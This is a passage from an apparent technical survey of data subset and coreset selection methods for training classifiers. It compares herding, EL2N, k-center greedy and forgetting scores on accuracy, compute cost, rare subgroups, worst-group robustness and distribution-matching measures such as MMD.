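Herding led the other methods on Tiny ImageNet by more than three points with 5% or 10% of the data, and it ranked first on ImageNet with 10%. With 30% of ImageNet, it no longer had an advantage over random selection.

The number of images per class may explain why herding helped here and not on CIFAR-10. A tenth of Tiny ImageNet contains 50 images per class, and the average of 50 random images can be far from the class average. A tenth of CIFAR-10 contains 500 per class, and 30% of ImageNet contains about 380, which is enough for the average of a random sample to be close to the class average. CUB-200 fits this explanation less well, because herding led random selection by only two points at 30%, although each class had just nine images.

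K-center greedy, which spreads its choices out within each class, ranked well below random selection. With the transformer it fell to tenth or eleventh in most comparisons. Transformers might depend more on ordinary examples because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images than ResNets do. That cannot be the whole reason, because the forgetting score, which favours images that a network learns and then misclassifies again, came first with the same transformer.

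EL2N keeps the images on which a network makes the largest errors early in training. It produced the worst result on CIFAR-10, reaching 14.98% accuracy with 5% of the images, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52%. Liu and Han's main comparison scored images after a single training pass, earlier than the method's inventors recommended, so they also tried scoring them later.

| Selection from CIFAR-10 | 5% kept | 10% kept |
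|---|---|---|
| EL2N, scored after 1 pass | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| EL2N, scored after 10 passes | 25.1% | 38.2% |
| EL2N, scored after 20 passes | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| Random | 62.0% | 72.8% |

Later scoring helped, but even the best version was more than 26 points behind random selection. These runs also help explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues found, where some classes might have lost most of their images. Liu and Han kept the same number from each class and the collapse still occurred, so class imbalance cannot be its main cause.

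### How far the chosen images lie from the class centres

To see what kind of images each method had kept, Liu and Han embedded the ImageNet training set with a ResNet-50 not used in the selection. They ranked the images in each class by distance from the class centre, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest. The medians below are for subsets containing 5% of the data.

| Method | Median position |
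|---|---|
| Herding | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.54 |
| GraNd | 0.66 |
| K-center greedy | 0.78 |
| EL2N | 0.78 |

GraNd, a relative of EL2N, scores an image by how much training on it would adjust the model. For k-center greedy and EL2N, 48% of the chosen images were among the 20% farthest from their class centre.

Herding's subset was only slightly more central than a random one, so its lead probably does not come from a strong preference for typical images. A subset can match its class's average and still include some images far from it, as long as they balance each other out.

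K-center greedy and EL2N chose images equally far from the class centre, but k-center greedy ranked higher on Tiny ImageNet. K-center greedy takes images from all sides of a class, while EL2N may take many that are hard for the same reason, so diversity may limit the harm when a subset is atypical. This is only tentative, because the distances come from one subset per method on ImageNet, not Tiny ImageNet.

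Liu and Han found the same division in medical images when they repeated the comparison on about 83,000 retinal scans in four classes. A network trained on all the scans reached 99.97% accuracy. With 5% of them, random selection reached 99.55% and herding 99.66%, but the forgetting score reached 89.67%, GraNd 39.33% and EL2N 27.65%. Guessing would give 25% if the classes were equally common. The scans are too easy to classify for the comparison to distinguish the good methods from one another, but it shows that choosing the hardest examples first can fail even on an easy task.

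The ranking of the methods changes when half or more of the data is kept. The forgetting score often ranked first at 50% and 70%, which fits the earlier evidence that hard examples become useful once the ordinary ones are well covered. The choice of method also matters much less at these sizes. At 70%, most methods on the larger natural-image datasets reached more than 90% of the accuracy obtained by training on the full dataset.

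### The time spent choosing

These rankings compare subsets of equal size and ignore the time needed to choose them. Before herding can discard anything, it has to train a network on the pool and calculate an embedding for every image. On ImageNet this took Liu and Han about 5.4 hours on one graphics processor. They found that the time was roughly

19,518 + 339f seconds

where f is the share of the data kept, so choosing a smaller subset saves almost no selection time. Scanning only part of the pool reduces the cost.

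Herding's best result on Tiny ImageNet was a 3.91-point lead over random selection when both used 10% of the data. A random subset of about 14% could match it. The time herding spent choosing its images would have been enough to enlarge the random subset to 30%.

Liu and Han then set eight time budgets for CIFAR-10, from about one minute to 15, and eight for Tiny ImageNet, from about eight minutes to 107. Each method could use the best tested combination of subset size and training length that fit the budget. They called a method sophisticated if it had to scan the whole dataset or train a scoring network first. The simple alternatives were a random subset, training on all the data for fewer passes, and repeated random sampling, which draws a new random subset for each pass.

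| Winner | CIFAR-10 budgets | Tiny ImageNet budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, balanced by class | 2 | 0 |
| All the data, for fewer passes | 5 | 3 |
| Repeated random sampling | 1 | 5 |
| Any sophisticated method | 0 | 0 |

At the smallest budgets, the sophisticated methods lost partly because selection left them no time for training. But selection time doesn't fully explain the results, because all sixteen winners stayed the same when Liu and Han recalculated the results as if herding's selection took no time.

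A small subset makes poor use of training time. A network can make 200 passes over 10% of CIFAR-10 or 20 passes over all of it in about the same time. Twenty passes over everything gave 91.0% accuracy, while 200 passes over the 10% chosen by herding gave 72.2%. Doubling the training to 400 passes raised herding's accuracy to 74.4%, about the same as a class-balanced random subset at 74.6%.

Some of the sixteen results were close, and the smallest margin was 0.2 points, over GraNd on CIFAR-10. When Liu and Han varied their estimated times at random by up to 10%, a sophisticated method won at least one CIFAR-10 budget in 332 of 2,000 simulations, and at least one Tiny ImageNet budget in 172 of 2,000. A few budgets were almost identical, so there were fewer than sixteen independent tests.

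On ImageNet, Liu and Han compared strategies that each took about 17 hours in total.

| Strategy | Share kept | Training passes | Hours spent choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 100% | 44 | 0 | 66.17% |
| Random, balanced by class | 70% | 63 | 0 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.45 | 64.12% |
| K-center greedy | 50% | 62 | 5.01 | 63.87% |
| Forgetting score | 50% | 64 | 4.56 | 63.24% |
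| EL2N | 50% | 40 | 9.12 | 61.30% |

The last three figures come from single runs. Neither of the two leading strategies assesses individual images, and training on all the data is perfectly representative of the pool. The objection about compute therefore applies to elaborate ways of finding a representative subset, and at least as much to methods that look for unusual examples.

Selecting a subset is easier to justify when researchers train on it many times. If selection takes c hours and each training run takes T hours, then K runs take c + KT hours, and the selection time per run falls as K grows. A random subset of the same size still takes less time, so selection is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on the 10% that herding had chosen with a ResNet-18 was 5.1 points more accurate than one trained on a random 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 2.0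 points, but balancing a random subset by class gave 2.2.

Other training methods may remove even that advantage. *Soft labels* give a probability for each class instead of naming one correct class. *Rethinking Coreset Selection* reports that soft labels improved every selection method, but that random selection with soft labels matched or beat the existing methods.

Liu and Han's time comparison assumes that every example already has a label. Where labels are the main expense, neither training on the whole pool nor herding as they ran it is an option, because both need every label. Their herding works class by class and takes its embedding from a network trained on all the labels.

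## What is lost when rare examples are left out

Liu and Han, like most researchers so far, ranked subsets by average accuracy on test images with the same mix as the pool. A subset can leave out a rare kind of image and still rank well, because that kind has almost no effect on the average. The best-known argument for keeping rare examples is that there may be so many rare kinds that together they make up a large share of all images, so leaving out many of them could lower average accuracy.

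### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why neural networks fit nearly all their training examples, including outliers and wrong labels, and still do well on new ones. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The argument runs as follows:

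1. A training set of n examples contains many subgroups with only one example each.
2. A classifier is unreliable on such a subgroup unless it trains on that example. The other examples do not reveal the label, so the classifier has to memorize it.
3. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorizing the label lowers the error by about 1/n. If the subgroup is far rarer, the gain is close to zero.
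4. A single example does not show how common its subgroup is, so a classifier that is to get the useful cases right must memorize the useless ones too.

In one of Feldman's distributions, half of all cases belong to 500 subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half to 500,000 subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. A coin toss decides which of two classes each subgroup belongs to. In a random training set of 1,000, about 184 examples are the only ones from one of the more common subgroups, and about 500 are the only ones from one of the rarer subgroups. A classifier that memorizes the label of every subgroup in the training set, including the roughly 132 with two or more examples, and guesses on the rest has an error of 34.2%. If it also guesses on the 684 subgroups with a single example, its error rises to 43.4%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the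 184, but nothing in the training set distinguishes them from the other 500.

The general result uses τ₁, the expected frequency of a subgroup from which exactly one of the n examples came:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subgroup and E is the average over subgroups. Feldman proved that every single example a classifier fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error. In the illustration τ₁ is about 0.27/n. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common), it is about 0.47/n, and 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, failing to fit them would add about 7 points to a lowest possible error of about 15%.

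The loss depends on how much of the data lies in subgroups with a frequency near 1/n. Feldman also proved that without such subgroups, ignoring the single examples barely reduces accuracy, however many there are. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later proofs that classifiers must memorize single examples, but cautions that it is unclear how far these proofs apply to more typical datasets.

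A model can't memorize an example that has been discarded, so the argument counts against subsets that contain only typical examples. The argument is weaker when the labeling budget is small. With 100 labels, a subgroup is worth one label if it makes up about 1% of the pool, and much rarer subgroups become worth labeling only as the budget grows. This fits Hacohen and colleagues' finding that typical examples are best when the budget is small and atypical ones when it is large.

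A selection method also has information that Feldman's classifier lacks. An image may be the only one of its kind among 100 labelled images but have 500 close neighbours in a pool of 50,000, which a density score would reveal. The score can therefore separate the useful cases from the useless ones unless the subgroup has only one member in the whole pool or the embedding does not place its members together.

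### Measuring memorization and influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images. They used two scores, which compare networks trained with and without a particular training example i:

memorization of i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

influence of i on test image j = P(correct on j, trained with i) − P(correct on j, trained without i)

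An example's memorization score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that a network does so without having trained on it. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If a photograph is classified correctly by 97% of the networks that trained on it and by 12% of those that did not, its score is 0.85. A typical image scores close to zero because networks classify it correctly whether or not they trained on it.

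Removing one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated all the scores together:

1. Train thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. They trained 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet.
2. For each training image, separate the networks that had it in their subset from those that did not.
3. Compare how often the two sets of networks classify that image correctly, and do the same for every test image.

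About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Training on the most typical two-thirds of ImageNet was therefore worse than training on a random two-thirds, but by less than a point. Zheng and colleagues found a bigger difference, nearly three points, when they removed the hardest 30% of CIFAR-10.

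Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
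| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang identified pairs of CIFAR-100 images in which correct classification of a test image depended on a training image. Most of the 888 test images in these pairs depended on only one training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. When they removed the paired training images, which are at most 2% of the training set, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. The loss on a fresh test set would probably be smaller, because they used these test images to choose what to remove.

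In most pairs the images look alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in one session, which are common in CIFAR-100. These pairs result from how people collected the data, so the benefit might not carry over to new photographs. But more than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and most of those pairs show similar objects photographed separately.

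Most memorized images did not strongly affect any test image. In CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of the 18,099 training images with memorization scores above 0.25 did. Some of the others may help with images outside the test set, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare subgroup can look the same statistically. Keeping every atypical image therefore also keeps examples that a model cannot learn, as in visual question answering.

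Atypical images are also hard to distinguish from typical ones in some embeddings. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept it fixed, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, because the fixed network had already learned to place atypical images near others with the same label. A selection method that measures distances in such an embedding may fail to identify the atypical images.

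### Predicting income from part of a census

If a model is meant to work for every group, its average accuracy can be misleading:

average accuracy = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the test set) × (the accuracy on that group)

If a group makes up 1% of the test set, accuracy on that group can fall from 100% to zero while lowering average accuracy by only one percentage point.

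Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested how the choice of subset affects a small group, using US Census data on 195,665 people in California. They trained linear regression models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from age, education, hours worked, race and five other features. One model used the full training data of about 156,500 people, and the others used samples one fifth that size. The miniature sample kept the population's proportions of age, sex and race. The density sample was more likely to include people from sparse regions of the data, so it covered the range of people more evenly. The third sample came from a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours sets whose members differ from one another.

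The parity gap in the table compares predictions for White people (62.2% of the data) and Native Americans (0.9%). A gap of 0.24 means roughly that, for some income level, the share of people predicted to earn less than that differs by 24 percentage points between the two groups.

| Training data | Mean squared error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.7912 | 0.2286 |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
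| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Determinantal point process | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

A model trained on the miniature was almost as accurate as one trained on the full data. Training on the density sample gave about 5% more error but reduced the parity gap by about a third. A linear model with few features has to compromise between groups, and changing their proportions in the sample changes the compromise. This differs from the long-tail argument, which concerns models flexible enough to learn each rare subgroup separately.

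A smaller parity gap means that predictions for the two groups are more alike, but not that predictions for Native Americans are more accurate. When the researchers compared people with the same actual income, the gap between groups fell from 0.0017 with the miniature to 0.0010 with the density sample, but this gap does not measure the error for each group either.

Even coverage also helped when the population changed. When the researchers applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density sample gave lower error than the miniature in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. They caution that the method helps a small group only if its members lie in sparse regions. If photographs of two groups look alike, for example, choosing varied photographs may not balance the groups.

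### Worst-class accuracy and class quotas

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, measured the accuracy of pruned networks on their worst class. Dynamic Uncertainty, a method that keeps the images whose predicted probabilities fluctuate most during training, arguably had the best average accuracy with one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst classes. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes completely, and these tended to be the ones on which a network trained on all the data already did poorly.

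Keeping the same number of images from each class prevents this, but it does not make the classifier equally accurate on every class. The researchers show why with two classes of points on a line. The easy class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns every point above a threshold to the hard class.

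| Mix of training examples | Best threshold for that mix | Error on easy class | Error on hard class | Average error, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Two hard for each easy | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Training on twice as many hard examples as easy ones equalizes the errors but makes the average 0.6 points worse. The errors are equal when the ratio of hard to easy examples matches the ratio of their standard deviations, which here is two to one.

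The researchers also tried removing the points closest to each class centre, as methods that discard typical examples do. This removed more of the easy class, whose points lie closer together, but the threshold hardly moved because the points near the boundary, which determine it, all remained in their original proportions. By contrast, drawing examples at random within each class, with the same class sizes, reduced the error on the hard class. Typical examples therefore still matter within each class, even when the hard class needs a larger quota.

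Real classes have no such simple standard deviations, so the DRoP method uses error rates. It trains a network on all the data and measures its accuracy r on each class, using held-out images. The share of class k to keep is

dₖ = d × (1 − rₖ) / Z

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose that three classes of 1,000 images have error rates of 10%, 20% and 60%, so Z is 30%. Keeping 30% of the data means keeping 100, 200 and 600 images, drawn at random within each class. To keep 60%, the formula would demand 1,200 images from the hardest class. The method takes all 1,000 and divides the other 200 between the remaining classes in the ratio of their error rates, which gives them about 267 and 533.

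Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised the worst-class accuracy of a VGG-19 network from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under six points. Worst-class accuracy is noisy because it is the lowest of 100 figures, each from only about 50 test images, but the same pattern appeared with other datasets and networks.

Another remedy, reweighting, multiplies the loss on each example by a weight. Vysogorets and colleagues tested a method that weights each class by its current error rate. On the full CIFAR-100, it raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, less than the 9.6 points from quotas on half the data. When they combined reweighting with a subset chosen by EL2N, the gap between classes stayed at about its original level. Reweighting cannot help a class that has no images left in the subset. It may also have little effect on a network that fits every training example,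 because a loss near zero stays near zero whatever its weight.

### Waterbirds on land

Quotas by class can miss a rare group within a class. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these photographs right but misclassify every waterbird on land. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it.

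In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied ten datasets with this problem. They balanced every subset by class as far as the data allowed, so missing classes cannot explain the results. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for some of the datasets, with 40% of the data kept. The hardest examples are those with the highest EL2N scores, and the easiest are those with the lowest. The last column is a direct test of choosing central examples, since it uses those closest to the centres of clusters found without labels.

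| Dataset | Random | Random, balanced by group | Hardest | Easiest | Closest to cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 37.1% |
| MetaShift (images) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 79.3% |
| Celeb-A (hair in portraits) | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than a random subset on nine of the ten datasets, and the examples closest to cluster centres did so on eight. This is the clearest evidence here against choosing only typical examples. The hardest examples beat random selection on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three, so choosing atypical examples does not reliably solve the problem.

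Shrinking a random subset of Waterbirds substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, while average accuracy stayed high. A random subset includes waterbirds on land in proportion to their share of the full dataset, but a small one contains too few of them for a network to learn to ignore the background.

Training on the hardest examples helped only when the subset was large enough, above about 10% of the data for Waterbirds and above 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments. In very small subsets, it gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than training on the easiest examples, except on one simple dataset of coloured digits. The better average accuracy from the easiest examples hid worst-group accuracy well below that of a random subset.

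A small group needs representative examples as well as enough of them. On Waterbirds and a dataset of cars in mismatched surroundings, researchers built small subsets with the same number of images from each group and varied only which images they took. Compared with random or easy images, the hardest images from each group gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy. Dropping the hardest 3% of the whole dataset before selection improved worst-group accuracy in several cases where selecting the hardest images had worked poorly, probably because some of the dropped images were mislabelled or too unusual to learn from.

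Balancing by group requires group labels, which most datasets lack. When a dataset has no such labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest favouring difficult examples, but only if the subset is large enough for a classifier trained on it to match the average accuracy of one trained on a random subset.

### Rare attacks in network traffic

In some datasets, the rare groups are labeled as classes of their own. In *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data*, Tsai, Zheng and Prakash (2025) studied records of network traffic, which a classifier has to sort into normal activity and types of attack. One dataset, CICIDS2017, has about 2.8 million records. More than 2.2 million are normal, 652 come from cross-site scripting, a kind of attack on websites, and 11 come from an attack called Heartbleed.

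The researchers found that difficulty varies much more between these classes than in CIFAR-10. Coverage-centric selection first discards the hardest examples, and in CICIDS2017 a cutoff of 1% removes every cross-site scripting record. Random selection would also be likely to miss these records at high pruning rates. If it kept one record in 1,000, about half of draws would contain no cross-site scripting.

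Their remedy applies an existing selection method within each class:

1. Give each class a share of the budget in proportion to its size, but never less than a fixed minimum.
2. If the total exceeds the budget, take one record at a time from the classes above the minimum, starting with the largest.
3. Choose each class's records separately, so that "hardest" means hardest for that class.

They compared the original version of coverage-centric selection with the class-by-class version. On CTU-13, a dataset of traffic from infected computers, both versions kept 1% of the data. Compared with training on all the data, the original version lowered accuracy by 7.59 points and recall, the share of attacks that the classifier detects, by 4.11 points. The class-by-class version lowered accuracy by 2.58 points and recall by 0.19. On CICIDS2017, with one record in 1,000 kept, selecting class by class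 raised recall by 14.32 points and accuracy by 3.51 over the original version. Accuracy understated the improvement because most of the traffic is normal.

The researchers measured how much difficulty differs between classes on a scale from 0, where every class has the same distribution of difficulty scores, to 1, where the distributions do not overlap. CIFAR-10 has a value of 0.043. Across their five datasets, the gain in accuracy tended to rise with this value, from 1.06 points at 0.067 to 7.57 points at 0.280 on images of blood cells. CTU-13 had the highest value, 0.489, but gained only 5.01 points.

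These quotas give rare examples only limited protection. Tsai and colleagues report recall across the attack classes but not for each one, so it is unclear whether the classifier detects the rarest attacks. A class can also contain subgroups, and a quota for the class does not guarantee that the subset includes each of them. In CICIDS2017, for example, the difficulty scores for one denial-of-service attack have several peaks, which the researchers think reflect different patterns of behaviour.

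## Measuring representativeness in a large dataset

A program can calculate how diverse a subset is from the subset alone, but to calculate how representative it is, the program has to compare the subset with something outside it. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, scored sets of real and synthetic training images with one formula for each property:

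diversity = 1 − the largest similarity between any two chosen images

representativeness = the minimum, over every reference image, of its similarity to the most similar chosen image

Only the second formula uses reference images. Mittal and colleagues took theirs from held-out validation data, while other researchers use the pool. The formula also measures a worst case, as the covering radius does, so papers that report "representativeness" may mean either a worst case or an average.

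Measuring representativeness takes much more computation than measuring diversity because it compares the subset with the whole pool. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so a 1% subset has 12,812. Checking the diversity of that subset takes 82 million comparisons between pairs of images. Comparing it with the whole pool takes 16.4 billion, 200 times as many.

Choosing a representative subset can cost more still. In its simplest form, the greedy Facility-Location algorithm needs the similarity between every two images in the pool:

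1,281,167 × 1,281,166 / 2 ≈ 820 billion pairs

Storing four bytes for each pair takes 3.3 terabytes. Working class by class would cut this to about 820 million pairs and 3.3 gigabytes, but it requires labels. Even then, the number of pairs grows with the square of the class size, which is why Liu and Han left three methods out of their ImageNet tests. K-center greedy needs far less memory because it stores only each image's distance to the nearest chosen example, but it still has to compare each new choice with the whole pool.

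### Two distances between distributions

A subset can have a low mean distance even if it contains the groups in the wrong proportions. Two other measures detect this mismatch because they compare the subset's whole distribution with the pool's.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity function k, such as the Gaussian one in MaxHerding. Using such a function is equivalent to turning each example x into a list of features ψ(x), which may be infinitely long, and multiplying the lists together. MMD is the distance between the subset's average list and the pool's:

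MMD² = ‖(1/B) × the sum of ψ(s) over S − (1/N) × the sum of ψ(x) over P‖²

Multiplying this out removes the features and leaves only similarities:

MMD² = average k within S + average k within P − 2 × average k between S and P

The averages within S and P include each example paired with itself. A subset has a low MMD if its members resemble the pool but not one another, so minimizing MMD favors both representativeness and diversity. Zhou and colleagues require the similarity function to be "characteristic", meaning that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Herding on plain embeddings reduces a weaker version of MMD, in which ψ(x) is the embedding itself.

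The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that the subset's weight, shared equally among the chosen examples, has to move to match the pool. In one dimension it is easy to calculate, because sorting both sets and matching them in order gives the smallest average.

The pool of 100 points from the first section has 49 points at 0, 49 at 4, and outliers at −20 and 10. With σ = 2, the similarity between 0 and 4 is e⁻² ≈ 0.135. For the subset (0, 4), the average similarity is 0.5677 within the subset, 0.5455 within the pool and 0.5564 between the two. MMD² is therefore 0.5677 + 0.5455 − 2 × 0.5564 = 0.0004.

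| Chosen points | Mean distance | MMD² | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.0004 | 0.26 |
| 0, 0, 0 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| 0 and 0 | 2.26 | 0.43 | 2.26 |
| −20 and 4 | 2.02 | 0.48 | 9.86 |
| −20 and 10 | 7.84 | 1.02 | 12.74 |

Taking three points from 0 and one from 4 leaves the mean distance unchanged, but the other two measures rise because three-quarters of the subset now comes from half of the pool. The MMD values depend on σ, because a very wide similarity function makes all the points seem similar and a very narrow one makes even neighbouring points seem unrelated.

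### Density in hundreds of dimensions

Another way to compare distributions is to estimate each one's density at points on a grid and compare the estimates. This works only when there are few dimensions. With 15 grid points along each dimension, three dimensions need 3,375 points, while an embedding with 768 dimensions would need more than 10^903.

Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Without Labels*, avoided the problem by reducing each image to three numbers:

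1. Pass the image through a pretrained network with 12 layers of 768 neurons, and record a histogram of each neuron's activations across the image.
2. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between each histogram and the same neuron's histogram for the whole dataset. A large distance means that the image is atypical for that neuron.
3. Take the mean and the standard deviation of the 768 distances in the last layer. These are the first two numbers. The standard deviation indicates whether the image is atypical for most neurons or only a few.
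4. Rank all the images by each of 39 such statistics, which come from every layer. The third number is the largest gap between any of an image's ranks and its median rank.

Each image is compared with one summary of the dataset, so the program never compares pairs of images. However, the three numbers measure only how atypical an image is, not what makes it atypical. Images of a foggy street and of a street with a rare vehicle could have the same three values. A subset that matches the pool in this space has the same mix of typical and atypical images, but may not have the same mix of contents.

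### 5,265 training runs

Hindel and colleagues then checked whether these numbers were linked to training results. They collected 5,265 earlier training runs on subsets chosen at random, by difficulty scores or by methods that don't use labels. The runs covered five datasets and three tasks: classifying images, labelling every pixel (segmentation) and estimating depth.

Each subset received two kinds of scores. The fidelity scores, which include Wasserstein distance and three comparisons of estimated densities, measure how closely the subset matches the pool's distribution. The coverage scores measure how much of the pool's range the subset reaches. One is the share of occupied cells in a 5 × 5 × 5 grid that contain a chosen image. Another is mean distance, which favors subsets drawn from dense regions, so the coverage scores don't measure diversity alone.

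The researchers calculated the correlation between each score and the trained model's performance. They compared only runs with subsets of the same relative size, then averaged the correlations for each kind of score.

| Dataset | Task | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| PascalVOC, everyday photographs | Segmentation | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | Segmentation | 0.28 | 0.04 |
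| Cityscapes-DVPS, street video | Segmentation | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Cityscapes-DVPS, street video | Depth | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SemanticKITTI-DVPS, driving video | Segmentation | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| SemanticKITTI-DVPS, driving video | Depth | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average | | 0.308 | 0.357 |

These correlations are weak. A linear relationship with fidelity would explain about 13% of the variation in performance (0.357 squared), compared with about 9% for coverage. If scores and performance both followed bell curves, the subset with the higher fidelity score would perform better in about 62% of comparisons between two subsets of the same size, and the figure for coverage would be 60%.

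Hindel and colleagues argue that the result is still substantial because it holds across many runs. The correlation with coverage is positive in all seven rows, and the correlation with fidelity is clearly positive in six. Random variation in training, which no property of the subset could predict, also lowers every correlation.

But many of the 5,265 runs share a selection method, so they are not independent tests. Subsets of the hardest images match the pool badly and also train poor classifiers at small budgets, so part of the correlation may only reflect that known failure. The researchers also picked their three numbers partly by checking which ones correlated best on these same runs, although the alternatives gave similar results. The evidence supports matching the distribution as a default when nothing else is known about a dataset. It is too weak for choosing between two subsets with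 similar scores, and it doesn't show that a better match causes better performance.

Cityscapes is the exception. Using difficulty scores from a full training run, the researchers found that the most atypical tenth of its images was 0.63 standard deviations harder than average. In PascalVOC, the hard images were concentrated among the most typical ones. The next table shows the results of keeping 10% of each dataset. For Cityscapes and PascalVOC, the results measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

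| Dataset | Random | Matching the distribution | Farthest-point selection | Hardest (EL2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.90% | 82.40% | 80.62% | 26.31% |
| PascalVOC | 55.56% | 59.21% | 57.60% | 29.12% |
| Cityscapes | 65.33% | 66.98% | 67.35% | 69.88% |

Keeping the hardest images worked best on Cityscapes and failed badly on the other two datasets. This may explain why matching the pool's distribution had no link with performance on Cityscapes, since a matching subset contains few of the hard images that helped there. But it doesn't explain why the link was strongest on Cityscapes-DVPS, which also shows streets. Redundancy may matter, because Cityscapes-DVPS is made of video, which contains many similar frames, while the makers of Cityscapes had already selected its single images. The researchers did not test this.

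The method matches the distribution without comparing pairs by using the one-dimensional shortcut. In one dimension, the best subset of B images comes from sorting the pool, dividing it into B equal groups and taking the middle image of each. In the 100-point pool with a budget of two, this gives 0 and 4. For three dimensions, the method sorts the images along ten different directions and prioritizes those that lie near the middle of a group in most of them. Sorting ImageNet ten times takes far less computation than comparing 820 billion pairs.

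### Duplicates that look typical

Density-based measures count every copy of an image. If the 100-point pool had 21 copies of the outlier at −20 instead of one, each copy would have 20 neighbours at distance zero. With K = 20, its typicality would then be as high as that of the points at 0 and 4. A subset that matched this pool would also have to take 17.5% of its examples from −20.

Whether a subset should include copies in proportion to their number depends on why the copies exist. It should if the same case will come up that often when the model is in use. But if a camera filmed a parked car for a minute, the number of frames reflects only how long the camera ran.

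Hindel and colleagues copied every CIFAR-10 image ten times and selected 25,000 of the 500,000 copies. Accuracy from training on the hardest images by AUM fell from 95.24% to 31.88%, because copies of the same hard image filled the subset. Their distribution-matching method skips images too close to one it has already chosen, and its accuracy fell only from 93.36% to 93.07%. Copying every image equally kept the pool's proportions the same, so the test shows that the method avoids choosing duplicates but not what happens when some images have many more copies than others.

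On the video datasets, taking frames at regular intervals was hard to beat when the researchers kept 10% to 30% of the data. Adding each frame's position in the video as a fourth number, which spreads the chosen frames over time, improved their distribution-matching method in nine of ten segmentation tests but only two of six depth tests.

### The choice of embedding

A subset can match the pool in one embedding but not in another. In Equilbey's experiments with eight MNIST embeddings, greedy k-center beat random selection with some embeddings but not with others. Hindel and colleagues calculated their atypicality ranking with three pretrained networks to check how much it depended on the network. The correlations between the rankings were 0.81 to 0.88.

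The networks agreed more at the extremes. Any two shared roughly 58% to 68% of the images in a 10% band at the end of the ranking, but only 16% to 28% in a band of the same size around the middle. Chance would give 10% in either band. Part of the difference is expected, since an image can leave the middle band in either direction. Still, the networks mostly agreed on which images were extreme, but ranked the rest differently.

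Measuring a subset's representativeness in the embedding used to choose it also makes the test circular. Zhou and colleagues calculated MMD in the same embedding their method uses, which may favour their subsets. Liu and Han avoided this problem by measuring distances from the class centres with a separate network.

### Which population?

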